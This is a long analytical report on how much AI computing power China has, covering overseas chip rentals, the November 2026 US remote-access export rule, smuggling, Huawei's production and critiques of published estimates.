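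Planned capacity is another source of error. If the ByteDance and Oracle cluster reaches 575,000 H100e, it will equal more than half of ChinaTalk's median. Counting it in full before the chips are running could therefore overstate the total by several hundred thousand H100e. Short rentals cause a similar problem, since 100,000 chips rented for three months provide only as much computing power as 25,000 rented for a year.

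The percentage that renting adds also depends on how much computing power China is assumed to have of its own. King writes that the rented chips in ChinaTalk's estimate would raise China's computing power by at least 80%, which implies that China has at most about 1.3 million H100e of its own. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million inside China, so renting adds 56% by ChinaTalk's figures.

Both estimates are also out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the leading designers had sold by the end of 2025. If the rental market grew in proportion and Chinese companies kept the same share, they would be renting about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2026 by King's lower figure, or 2.2 million by ChinaTalk's median. These figures are probably too high, because many chips shipped late in the year will not be running yet and the American labs may have taken a larger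 share. Chan reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2027. The share is already 36% by ChinaTalk's figures, but the institute made its projection before the new US rule.

### What customer reports would reveal

Cloud companies could replace most of these assumptions with facts. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their capacity serves companies headquartered in China, and none gave a figure. If providers reported each customer's ultimate parent company, the chip models it used, the number of chips, their location and the hours of use, estimators would no longer need a multiplier for undiscovered rentals or a guess at China's share of the market.

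The Biden administration proposed such a "know your customer" rule in January 2024, and ChinaTalk wants the government to revive it. Customer reports would still miss a Chinese company that rented through a front company or from a reseller. They would also not separate training from inference unless providers inspected their customers' workloads. Tan notes that providers are technically able to do this but generally say they do not, partly to protect privacy.

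The November 2026 rule should produce some of this information, because overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies now have to identify their end users, according to ABC News. But outsiders may learn little unless Congress publishes the licence records, as it did for the H200.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export. It is also not a ban, since BIS will review licence applications case by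 case.

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is about 758 of either chip. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which gives almost the same limit. The limit is only 200 to 220 B300s (roughly three racks of 72 chips), depending on the version, because TPP counts the B300's very high speed at 4 bits.

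The AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship without a licence up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, to each customer outside the restricted countries, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new threshold is less than half that, and it limits total capacity in use rather than annual shipments.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid:

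- **Linked sites:** Data centres count as one if their operators connect them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, Morrison Foerster explains.
- **Changes of use:** A data centre that imported its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later starts providing Chinese companies with more than the threshold. This applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original purchase.
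- **Foreign-made equipment:** The rule still covers controlled chips after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign server, however small a share of its value they make up.
- **Existing customers:** Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance could benefit from this more than most companies, but it could switch the same chips between recommending videos and training a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption would therefore have to know what its customer was running.

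BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporters file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the country licence. Oracle, for example, could send chips to its own site in Johor without one, but it would still need a data-centre licence to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP there.

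### Splitting capacity below the threshold

A Chinese company could try to rent from many unconnected data centres, each below the limit. Tan warns that renters can spread training over several clusters, and can hide their identity with shell companies and their location with virtual private networks. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 separate sites of 758 H100s each to match ChinaTalk's median this way alone.

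Splitting chips across sites works badly for training. At 20% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. A company could combine many sites in one training run, but the sites would have to exchange results over slow long-distance links. Connecting them closely enough to work as one system could make them count as linked data centres under the rule.

Splitting works well for inference because each copy of a model can run on its own. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on eight H200s, so a site just below the limit could hold more than 90 copies. Companies could serve foreign users from dozens of such sites and keep their larger clusters for training. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training much more than inference, as long as BIS can identify the real customers. Tan doubts that BIS has enough staff to do this, citing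 findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that checking hardware shipments already stretched BIS.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 in issuing the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen that before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused the Commerce Department of acting too late to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

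BIS has a reasonably firm basis for the main requirement, because it has long been able to attach conditions to chip exports. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without overturning it. The rule's statements about past deals are more open to challenge, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres "contestable". Part of the disagreement is probably over the word "for" in the older requirement, which covered chips "for" companies headquartered in China. BIS could argue that chips a cloud company bought to fill an order from ByteDance were for ByteDance. The cloud company could reply that BIS had treated renting as outside its rules since 2009.

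The rule also seems to leave a gap inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American data centre is not an export, so BIS has few tools to stop a Chinese company from renting chips there. Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones. The companies may be reluctant, because US intelligence agencies can more easily collect information from American providers.

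The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by counting remote access as an export. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would let BIS require licences for cloud services and impose civil and criminal penalties, but would not oblige it to.

### What the rule costs, and who bears it

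John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that China had exploited such loopholes for years. Supporters argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a company that can use the same chip over the internet, and that Chinese companies were using American hardware to catch up with American AI developers.

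Tan sets out the opposing argument that Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once. While Chinese companies depended on rented chips, the United States could threaten to cut them off, and it might also learn from what they ran. China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did after the US expanded its controls in 2025. Beijing has called the new rule "economic coercion", Chan reports, but had not announced such retaliation by early December.

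Nvidia's direct loss is probably small relative to the company's size. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is about $4.5 billion, or 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its current rate. Alibaba planned to spend more abroad than Tencent. Losing ByteDance as a customer could matter more to Oracle than to Nvidia.

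The host countries have more at stake. American cloud companies are investing over $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Operators that cannot get a licence will have to find other customers. Some operators may prefer Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, but China has very few to export.

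### Smuggling, Huawei or less computing power

Chinese companies are turning first to domestic chips. AsiaOne reports that Tencent may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers. Huawei would remain the largest of these suppliers, and Enflame, which Tencent backs, would also be likely to gain. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon.

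Those suppliers cannot replace the rented chips quickly. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power Chinese companies rent is larger than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026, which other customers are already competing for, and the rule's foundry provisions make it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. Smuggling would not replace the rented chips quickly either. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025. At that rate, smugglers would need about two years to bring in as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent, on top of meeting existing demand. If the reported 600,000 H200s are still in Hong Kong, Beijing could replace some of the rented computing power faster by letting them into the mainland.

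Chinese companies are unlikely to replace all of the lost capacity for now. Three of Reuters' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company's long-term plan to reach 20 gigawatts of data centres might shrink. Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", though he expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the longer run. As of 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had not decided how much spending to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

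## Adding up the total and checking it

ChinaTalk's median estimates for the four channels add up to about 2.8 million H100e as of roughly the start of 2026. Licensed imports provide 463,000, smuggling 452,000, domestic production 904,000 and renting abroad 1,026,000. About 1.8 million of the total is inside China.

ChinaTalk gives the total a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It added the low ends together and the high ends together, as in its range for smuggling, which makes the interval too wide if the errors are independent. Independent errors can instead be combined by squaring the distance from each median to its limit, adding the squares and taking the square root. The upward distances of 107,000, 893,000, 196,000 and 774,000 combine to 1.2 million, and the downward ones to 0.6 million. The interval is then about 2.2 million to 4 million, with smuggling and renting accounting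 for nearly all of the upward uncertainty.

The errors are probably not fully independent. The estimates for smuggling and renting both include a guess at how much reporters missed, and if reporters generally find less than the estimators assume, both estimates are too low. A sensible interval is therefore wider than one that assumes independent errors but narrower than one that assumes all the errors run in the same direction. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, a much wider range than either.

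### China's share of the world total

China's share of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 depends on which chips count as China's:

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports and Huawei's chips | 1,163,000 | 5.8% |
| With other Chinese designers' chips | 1,367,000 | 6.8% |
| With smuggled chips | 1,819,000 | 9.1% |
| With rented chips | 2,845,000 | 14.2% |

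Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5% because it covers only the chips in the first row of the table. It puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a later estimate, based on customs and production data, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. This is close to the table's 9% for chips inside the country, although the later estimate probably covers part of 2026.

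Both totals have grown since then. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and Nvidia's expected 23 million for the year would make up most of the increase. A rough update for China looks like this:

| Channel | End of 2026, H100e | Low and high assumptions |
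|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 520,000–560,000 | Range for Nvidia's H200 sales |
| Domestic production | 1.8–2.0 million | Huawei's expected output alone, or with its rivals' |
| Smuggling | 0.6–1.1 million | ChinaTalk's total plus half its 2025 flow, or Epoch AI's total plus all of its 2025 flow |
| Remote access | 1.0–2.2 million | No growth, or growth in line with the world market |
| **Total** | **3.9–5.9 million** | |

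China's share of the world total would then be 8% to 12%, down from 14%, even though its own stock had grown by 40% to 100%. The range shows the effect of the listed assumptions and is not a 90% interval.

### Counting workloads instead of chips

Nick Corvino, who wrote the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's study, asked how many chips China would need for the AI work it does:

1. Inference keeps about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers who build on AI models use 50,000 of them, surveillance, military and industrial systems 45,000, and recommendation algorithms 30,000. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.
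2. Deployed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep spare capacity for busy periods. China therefore needs 431,000 H100e for inference.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino starts from the 2.8 million hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds half, because he thinks Chinese labs understate their use. The yearly total equals about 71 runs of that size.
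4. A training chip is in use for four months a year, at 80%, which comes to 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives 128,000 H100e.
5. Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that this is 20% of China's whole fleet, which gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides by 20%, which multiplies the answer by five. The 20% figure comes from conversations and from the range others commonly propose. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

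He also divides the wrong number. He defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, both inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. On average, 237,000 chips are in use for inference and about 34,000 for training, a total of 271,000.

| Share of the fleet in use | Fleet, dividing 558,000 | Fleet, dividing 271,000 |
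|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 50% | 1.1 million | 0.5 million |

Corvino's central estimate should be about 1.4 million by his own definition. It would be 2.8 million only if either about 10% of the chips were working at any moment or four-fifths of them were not yet assigned to any work.

The figure for inference is also doubtful. Corvino assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. Chinese users were using 100 trillion tokens a day by the end of 2025, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At Corvino's rate, that would require 5.2 million H100e running continuously, which is 22 times Corvino's figure for all inference and far more than China has. Liu (2026), in *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*, reports an official total of about 21,100 trillion tokens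 for the whole of 2025, which would still require 3 million H100e.

The assumed speed is almost certainly too low. Huawei's measurements on the Ascend 910C imply about 9 million tokens per H100e-hour for writing answers and 32 million for reading prompts. At those speeds, processing 100 trillion tokens a day would take between 130,000 and 450,000 H100e, depending on the mix of reading and writing. Corvino's estimate of 237,000 falls within that range, so it may be about right even though one of the rates behind it is wrong.

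### What two matching estimates are worth

The supply-side and demand-side totals differ by only about 2%, and ChinaTalk reports that the two analysts did not compare notes until they had finished. However, if both methods are unbiased and their ranges of 1.8 to 4.8 million and 1.9 to 5.6 million are treated as 90% intervals, the estimates would fall within 2% of each other less than one time in twenty. The closeness is therefore mostly luck, and a gap of a million would have been almost as strong a check.

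The two numbers may not be fully independent either. Anyone who estimates what share of China's chips is in use must already have some idea of how many chips there are. If the experts who suggested 10% to 30% had a total of 2 or 3 million in mind, the demand-side estimate partly reflects that guess.

Demand does set a minimum, because China could hardly run its AI services and train its models with fewer than about 558,000 H100e if Corvino's workloads are roughly right. If inference grew fivefold in 2026 and nothing else changed, by his method China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year, about twice what the four channels could supply. Daily token use rose by 40% in the first quarter, so Chinese companies must be using their chips more fully or more efficiently than before. A fixed 20% would therefore be wrong even if it was right at the start.

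### The Chinese government's figure

In January 2026 a vice minister of industry, Zhang Yunming, said that China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025 (Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026)). An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 operations a second, so this is 1,590,000 petaflops. He gave no precision, and the conversion depends on it:

- At 16 bits, an H100 peaks at 0.989 petaflops, and 1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 gives 1.61 million H100e.
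- At 8 bits, it peaks at 1.979 petaflops, and the same total is only 0.80 million H100e.

The National Data Administration's annual report showed in June that the official figure is for 16-bit floating point (FP16). If it were for 8 bits, it would be less than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, and one of the two would have to be badly wrong. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the report's figure with the FP16 label. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (CCPIT, 2026), an English account of the same report, omits the label, so a reader could still easily get an answer that is off by half.

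The figure of 1.61 million presumably excludes chips rented abroad, so the fair comparison is with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million for chips inside China. It is 12% lower than that, but 18% higher than ChinaTalk's total without smuggled chips, which suggests that the government counts some of them. Owning a smuggled chip doesn't break Chinese law, so companies have little reason to hide one from Beijing.

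This is a better check than the demand-side estimate, but the official number also has weaknesses. If officials added up speeds from Nvidia's brochures, they may have used the sparse figures, which would double the contribution of those chips. The official total may also include older or smaller processors that ChinaTalk leaves out. Officials also could not observe much of the capacity directly. In December 2025 the national monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops, or 54% of the total (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). By March it covered 1.37 million of 1.88 million petaflops (CGTN, 2026).

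Newer government figures make it possible to compare flows as well as stocks. The table's figure for September 2025 comes from the growth rate officials gave a year later.

| End of | Exaflops, 16-bit | H100e | Added in the quarter, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1,066,000 | 269,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1,608,000 | 542,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1,901,000 | 293,000 |
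| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2,209,000 | 308,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2,621,000 | 412,000 |

The first figure is from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) by CAICT, a state research academy, and the last is from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). Additions in the last quarter of 2025 were nearly twice those in the quarters before and after. No known delivery of chips explains the difference. Officials may have widened their coverage or collected overdue reports at the end of the year, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

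The computing power added in 2026 closely matches the estimated supply. Officials recorded additions of about 1 million H100e in nine months. Huawei and its rivals would have produced about 800,000 in that time, three-quarters of their expected output for the year. The H200s that reached the mainland add 40,000 to 70,000, and smuggling adds 180,000 to 360,000 if it ran at between half and all of the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025. The total supply is 1.0 to 1.2 million, and some of those chips would still have been waiting for installation in September.

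The industry ministry also publishes a utilisation rate for computing facilities, which was 71.4% in mid-2026, as Yan (2026) reports in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*. This figure does not refute Corvino's 20%, because the ministry does not define the rate in that report, and it may measure how full the racks are. By that measure, a rack full of idle chips would count as fully used.

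### Why smuggled chips are a third of the total or a sixth

The table separates the two reasons for the gap between Epoch AI's share and ChinaTalk's, the number of smuggled chips and the treatment of rented ones:

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Share of chips inside China | Share with rented chips included |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100e | 25% | 16% |
| Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e | 33% | 22% |

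The two published shares differ by 17 percentage points. Leaving out rented chips accounts for 9 to 11 of those points, and Epoch AI's higher count accounts for the rest. The uncertainty about how many chips were smuggled matters more than either. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million smuggled chips would make up more than half of those in China.

Smuggled chips' share of the total inside China is the better measure of how much hardware the controls failed to keep out. Their share of a total that includes rented chips is the better measure of how much Chinese companies would lose if smuggling stopped. This second share will rise if the November 2026 rule cuts off rented chips, even if smugglers bring in nothing more.

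The split between smuggled and domestic chips is unclear because some domestic chips contain foreign parts. In 2025, Huawei used smuggled HBM to make roughly 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, which amount to 114,000 H100e. Moving them from the domestic row to the smuggled one would leave the total unchanged but raise ChinaTalk's figure for the smuggled share inside China from 25% to 31%.

The share of China's computing power that comes from chips it got or made by breaking US rules could be much higher once Huawei's TSMC dies are counted. Huawei got more than 2.9 million of them, enough for all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count, which contain only about 1.9 million logic dies. If every one of those Ascends used TSMC dies, the share would be 63%. The true share is lower because SMIC supplied some of the dies.

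### Dead, idle and double-counted chips

Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* subtracts chips that have burned out. Epoch AI argues that retirements have little effect because most chips are recent, and most of China's are too. The A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally up to 2023 make up less than 8% of ChinaTalk's total, so even if half of them have failed, the total is at most about 4% too high.

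Chips that have arrived but are not yet running matter more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that if installation takes one quarter, 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were running. The same proportion would reduce the 1.82 million inside China to about 1.5 million, slightly below the official figure.

Double counting can cause an error just as large. Until April 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its data on chip owners, once under Oracle and again under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, according to its *Changelog* (2026). In China's total, Megaspeed's missing chips are the most likely to be counted twice. Including them as both smuggled and rented would make the total 4% too high.

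Epoch AI added smuggled chips to the same data at the end of that month, as a separate category that users have to switch on (Epoch AI's *FAQ*). Anyone who includes that category and then adds the 660,000 from the smuggling study will count every smuggled chip twice.

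## Working out whether the controls slowed or sped up Chinese chipmaking

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Huawei will probably make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the newest ones. Critics of the export controls cite the growth in production, while supporters point to the shortage.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the best-known critic of the controls, argued in remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December that keeping American suppliers out of China could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its lead. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has also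 said that American pressure made China's chip industry grow faster, according to OKDIARIO's *Washington tried to slow China's chips* (2026).

On the other side, Patel and colleagues argue that the controls have kept Huawei's output far below what its factories could support, and McGuire cites Huawei's weak position as evidence that the controls are working. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, opposes the United States selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in restricting these sales.

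### Each type of control has its own effect

| US control | Effect on demand | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Customers buy more Chinese AI chips | None at first, though higher profits can pay for new factories |
| Foreign factories, such as TSMC | Chinese designers need more from SMIC | Fewer logic dies |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Chip designers need more from CXMT | Fewer finished AI chips |
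| Chipmaking equipment | Factories buy more Chinese tools | Fewer advanced wafers and lower yields |

China's annual output of AI chips is limited by customer demand or factory capacity, whichever is lower. Suppose that without any controls, customers would buy 1 million Chinese chips a year and factories could make 4 million, so output would be 1 million. A ban on foreign AI chips raises demand to 5 million, so output rises to 4 million. A ban on foreign memory then cuts capacity to 1.5 million, and output falls to that level.

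In this example, the chip ban helped Chinese makers, as Huang says, and the memory ban cut their output by 2.5 million chips, as his opponents say. Output is still higher than it would have been without any controls. We therefore can't conclude from rising sales that the memory controls failed, or from a memory shortage that the chip ban did nothing for Huawei.

Supply currently limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can sell. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues says SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and Chinese designers have raised their prices. More demand would mostly make customers wait longer. For now, the chip ban can help Huawei mainly by increasing its profits and giving customers a reason to adapt their software to its chips.

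### How much demand has shifted to Chinese chips

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. The forecast is based on orders received by the spring, mostly for the Ascend 950PR. Huawei's output seems to have grown about as fast, which suggests that the increase doesn't come from higher prices alone. Patel and colleagues' breakdown by model implies output of roughly 550,000 H100e in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates 867,000 for 2026, an increase of 58%. The September price rises could push revenue above the forecast.

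The table shows IDC's chip counts for the first half of 2026, from 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), beside those for 2025. The smaller unit counts are calculated from market shares.

| Designer | 2025, chips | Share | January–June 2026, chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 140,000 | 7% |
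| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | In "Others" | | 60,000 | 3% |
| Others, including AMD | 500,000 | 12% | 380,000 | 19% |

Nine of the eleven Chinese designers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier. Some grew from almost nothing. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, so it had earned only about $9 million a year before. Several designers have also sold shares to the public, so investors who expect a protected market are already paying for development.

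Xu said in September that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but conceded that Nvidia's share is hard to measure (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). IDC's count of chips for the first half of the year contradicts his claim. He may be right about revenue from legal sales, since Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

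That small figure also makes IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips hard to interpret. Few of them can be licensed H200s, and IDC does not specify the models or whether the count includes the B200 and B300. The chips would add about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s, or 1.7 million if all were B200s. Huawei's share of the computing power sold in China could therefore be much larger or much smaller than its 28% share of chips.

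Huang's argument also depends on who closed the market. Washington has allowed H200 sales since January 2026, but Beijing has let few of the chips in, and Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year. Huawei would therefore have kept much of its protection even under a looser American policy. Huang could reply that Beijing's policy is a response to American bans. ServerNews reports that Chinese officials pushed harder for domestic chips after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025, and Xu argues that Chinese chips are slower but their supply is secure. If Beijing is responding to the bans, they can lead to protection for Chinese chipmakers that continues after Washington lifts them.

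Huawei has filled only part of the gap. Huang valued China's AI market at $50 billion in 2025, about four times Huawei's expected revenue for 2026. In May 2026 he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and China had all the chips it needed, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Xu has since admitted Huawei cannot make enough chips even for customers in China.

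Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, so $12 billion in annual AI chip sales could pay for a good deal of expansion even after costs. But Huawei bought the equipment before its AI chips earned that much, which suggests that it would have built factories even without that revenue.

Software may be the most lasting benefit of the controls for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon, argues that software was a bigger obstacle than hardware and that leading AI labs depend less on Nvidia's CUDA than they did two years ago. Huawei has an interest in making this claim, but DeepSeek's release of tools for Huawei's Ascend chips supports it. Customers who have rewritten their programs for Ascend chips will find it easier to keep buying them if Nvidia returns to China.

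### How much the memory controls have reduced output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would finish about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, compared with more than 5 million if it had enough memory for every logic die. The table compares their forecasts with later evidence.

| Forecast or estimate for 2026 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, limited by memory | 300,000 | 228,000 |
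| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 633,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 867,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Patel and colleagues, with unlimited memory | Over 5 million | Over 3.8 million |

The forecast of 300,000 was much too low, because IDC counted almost twice as many Huawei chips in the first six months alone. At that rate, the full-year total would be 1.14 million. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million therefore requires a faster second half, which is plausible because the 950PR entered mass production only in March. Huawei had planned only 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to the Bloomberg report in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

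Patel and colleagues were wrong on two points. They expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for another 430,000 910Cs. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it and sold the chip in large numbers. Their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM was more accurate, as Epoch AI estimates 240,000.

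The figure of 5 million is a poor guide to what Huawei would have made without the memory controls. At eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, it would have needed 50 million stacks, nearly four times China's whole stockpile, during a worldwide memory shortage. A more cautious assumption is that Huawei could have bought another 13 million stacks in 2026:

1. Those stacks would make 1.3 million 910Cs, or about 990,000 H100e, in place of the chips that used old or smuggled memory.
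2. The 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM would add 500,000 H100e.
3. The total of about 1.5 million H100e is 70% more than Epoch AI's estimate of actual output.

Huawei would need 5.7 million good logic dies for this, which is well below Grunewald's estimate of 8.6 million but above the lowest estimates of SMIC's capacity. The memory controls therefore probably reduced the computing power Huawei could make in 2026 by at least two-fifths. Compared with what Huawei could have made with unlimited memory, the reduction would be about three-quarters.

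Beijing's requests in trade talks also fit this result. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. The controls do more by blocking HBM imports than by holding back CXMT. CXMT would have struggled with HBM anyway, and it can still buy important Japanese equipment and run older bonding tools more slowly.

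The effect of the equipment controls is harder to measure, partly because memory supply is currently the tighter limit on output. SMIC has lacked EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government cancelled an export licence under American pressure. Without them, it has had lower yields and slower production. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese chip and memory makers could not maintain even their current output without foreign tools that Washington could control but mostly has not.

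McGuire compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's instead. In his aggressive case, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 also give about 4%. The ratio matters for the race between the US and China, but it does not show how much the controls slowed Huawei, because it would fall whenever Nvidia's output grew faster than Huawei's.

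### What China was doing before 2022

China's drive for self-sufficiency is much older than the controls on AI chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists many of the early measures in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, also at CSIS, describe later ones in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

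- 2006: A national science plan called for self-sufficiency in chips.
- 2014–15: Beijing began its largest chip funding programme and set a target of making 70% of the country's chips at home by 2025. A technical roadmap also called for a Chinese EUV machine before 2030.
- 2018: Washington restricted sales of American chips to the telecoms company ZTE. Beijing then directed local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the industry.
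- 2019: The memory maker YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work on replacing American technology, although no significant US controls yet applied to YMTC.
- 2021: The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support.
- 2024: A third round of the state chip fund began, and put $2 billion into CXMT. The industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027.
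- 2025–26: Officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips and reportedly planned a cap on imports of advanced AI chips. Domestic suppliers are under pressure to meet up to 80% of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

The goals and much of the money thus came before 2022, while the strictest buying rules came afterwards. This fits Shivakumar and colleagues' argument that the controls solved an old problem for Beijing, because the risk of losing foreign supplies gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch to domestic chips. Beijing had pressed them to do so for decades, with disappointing results because foreign chips were usually better.

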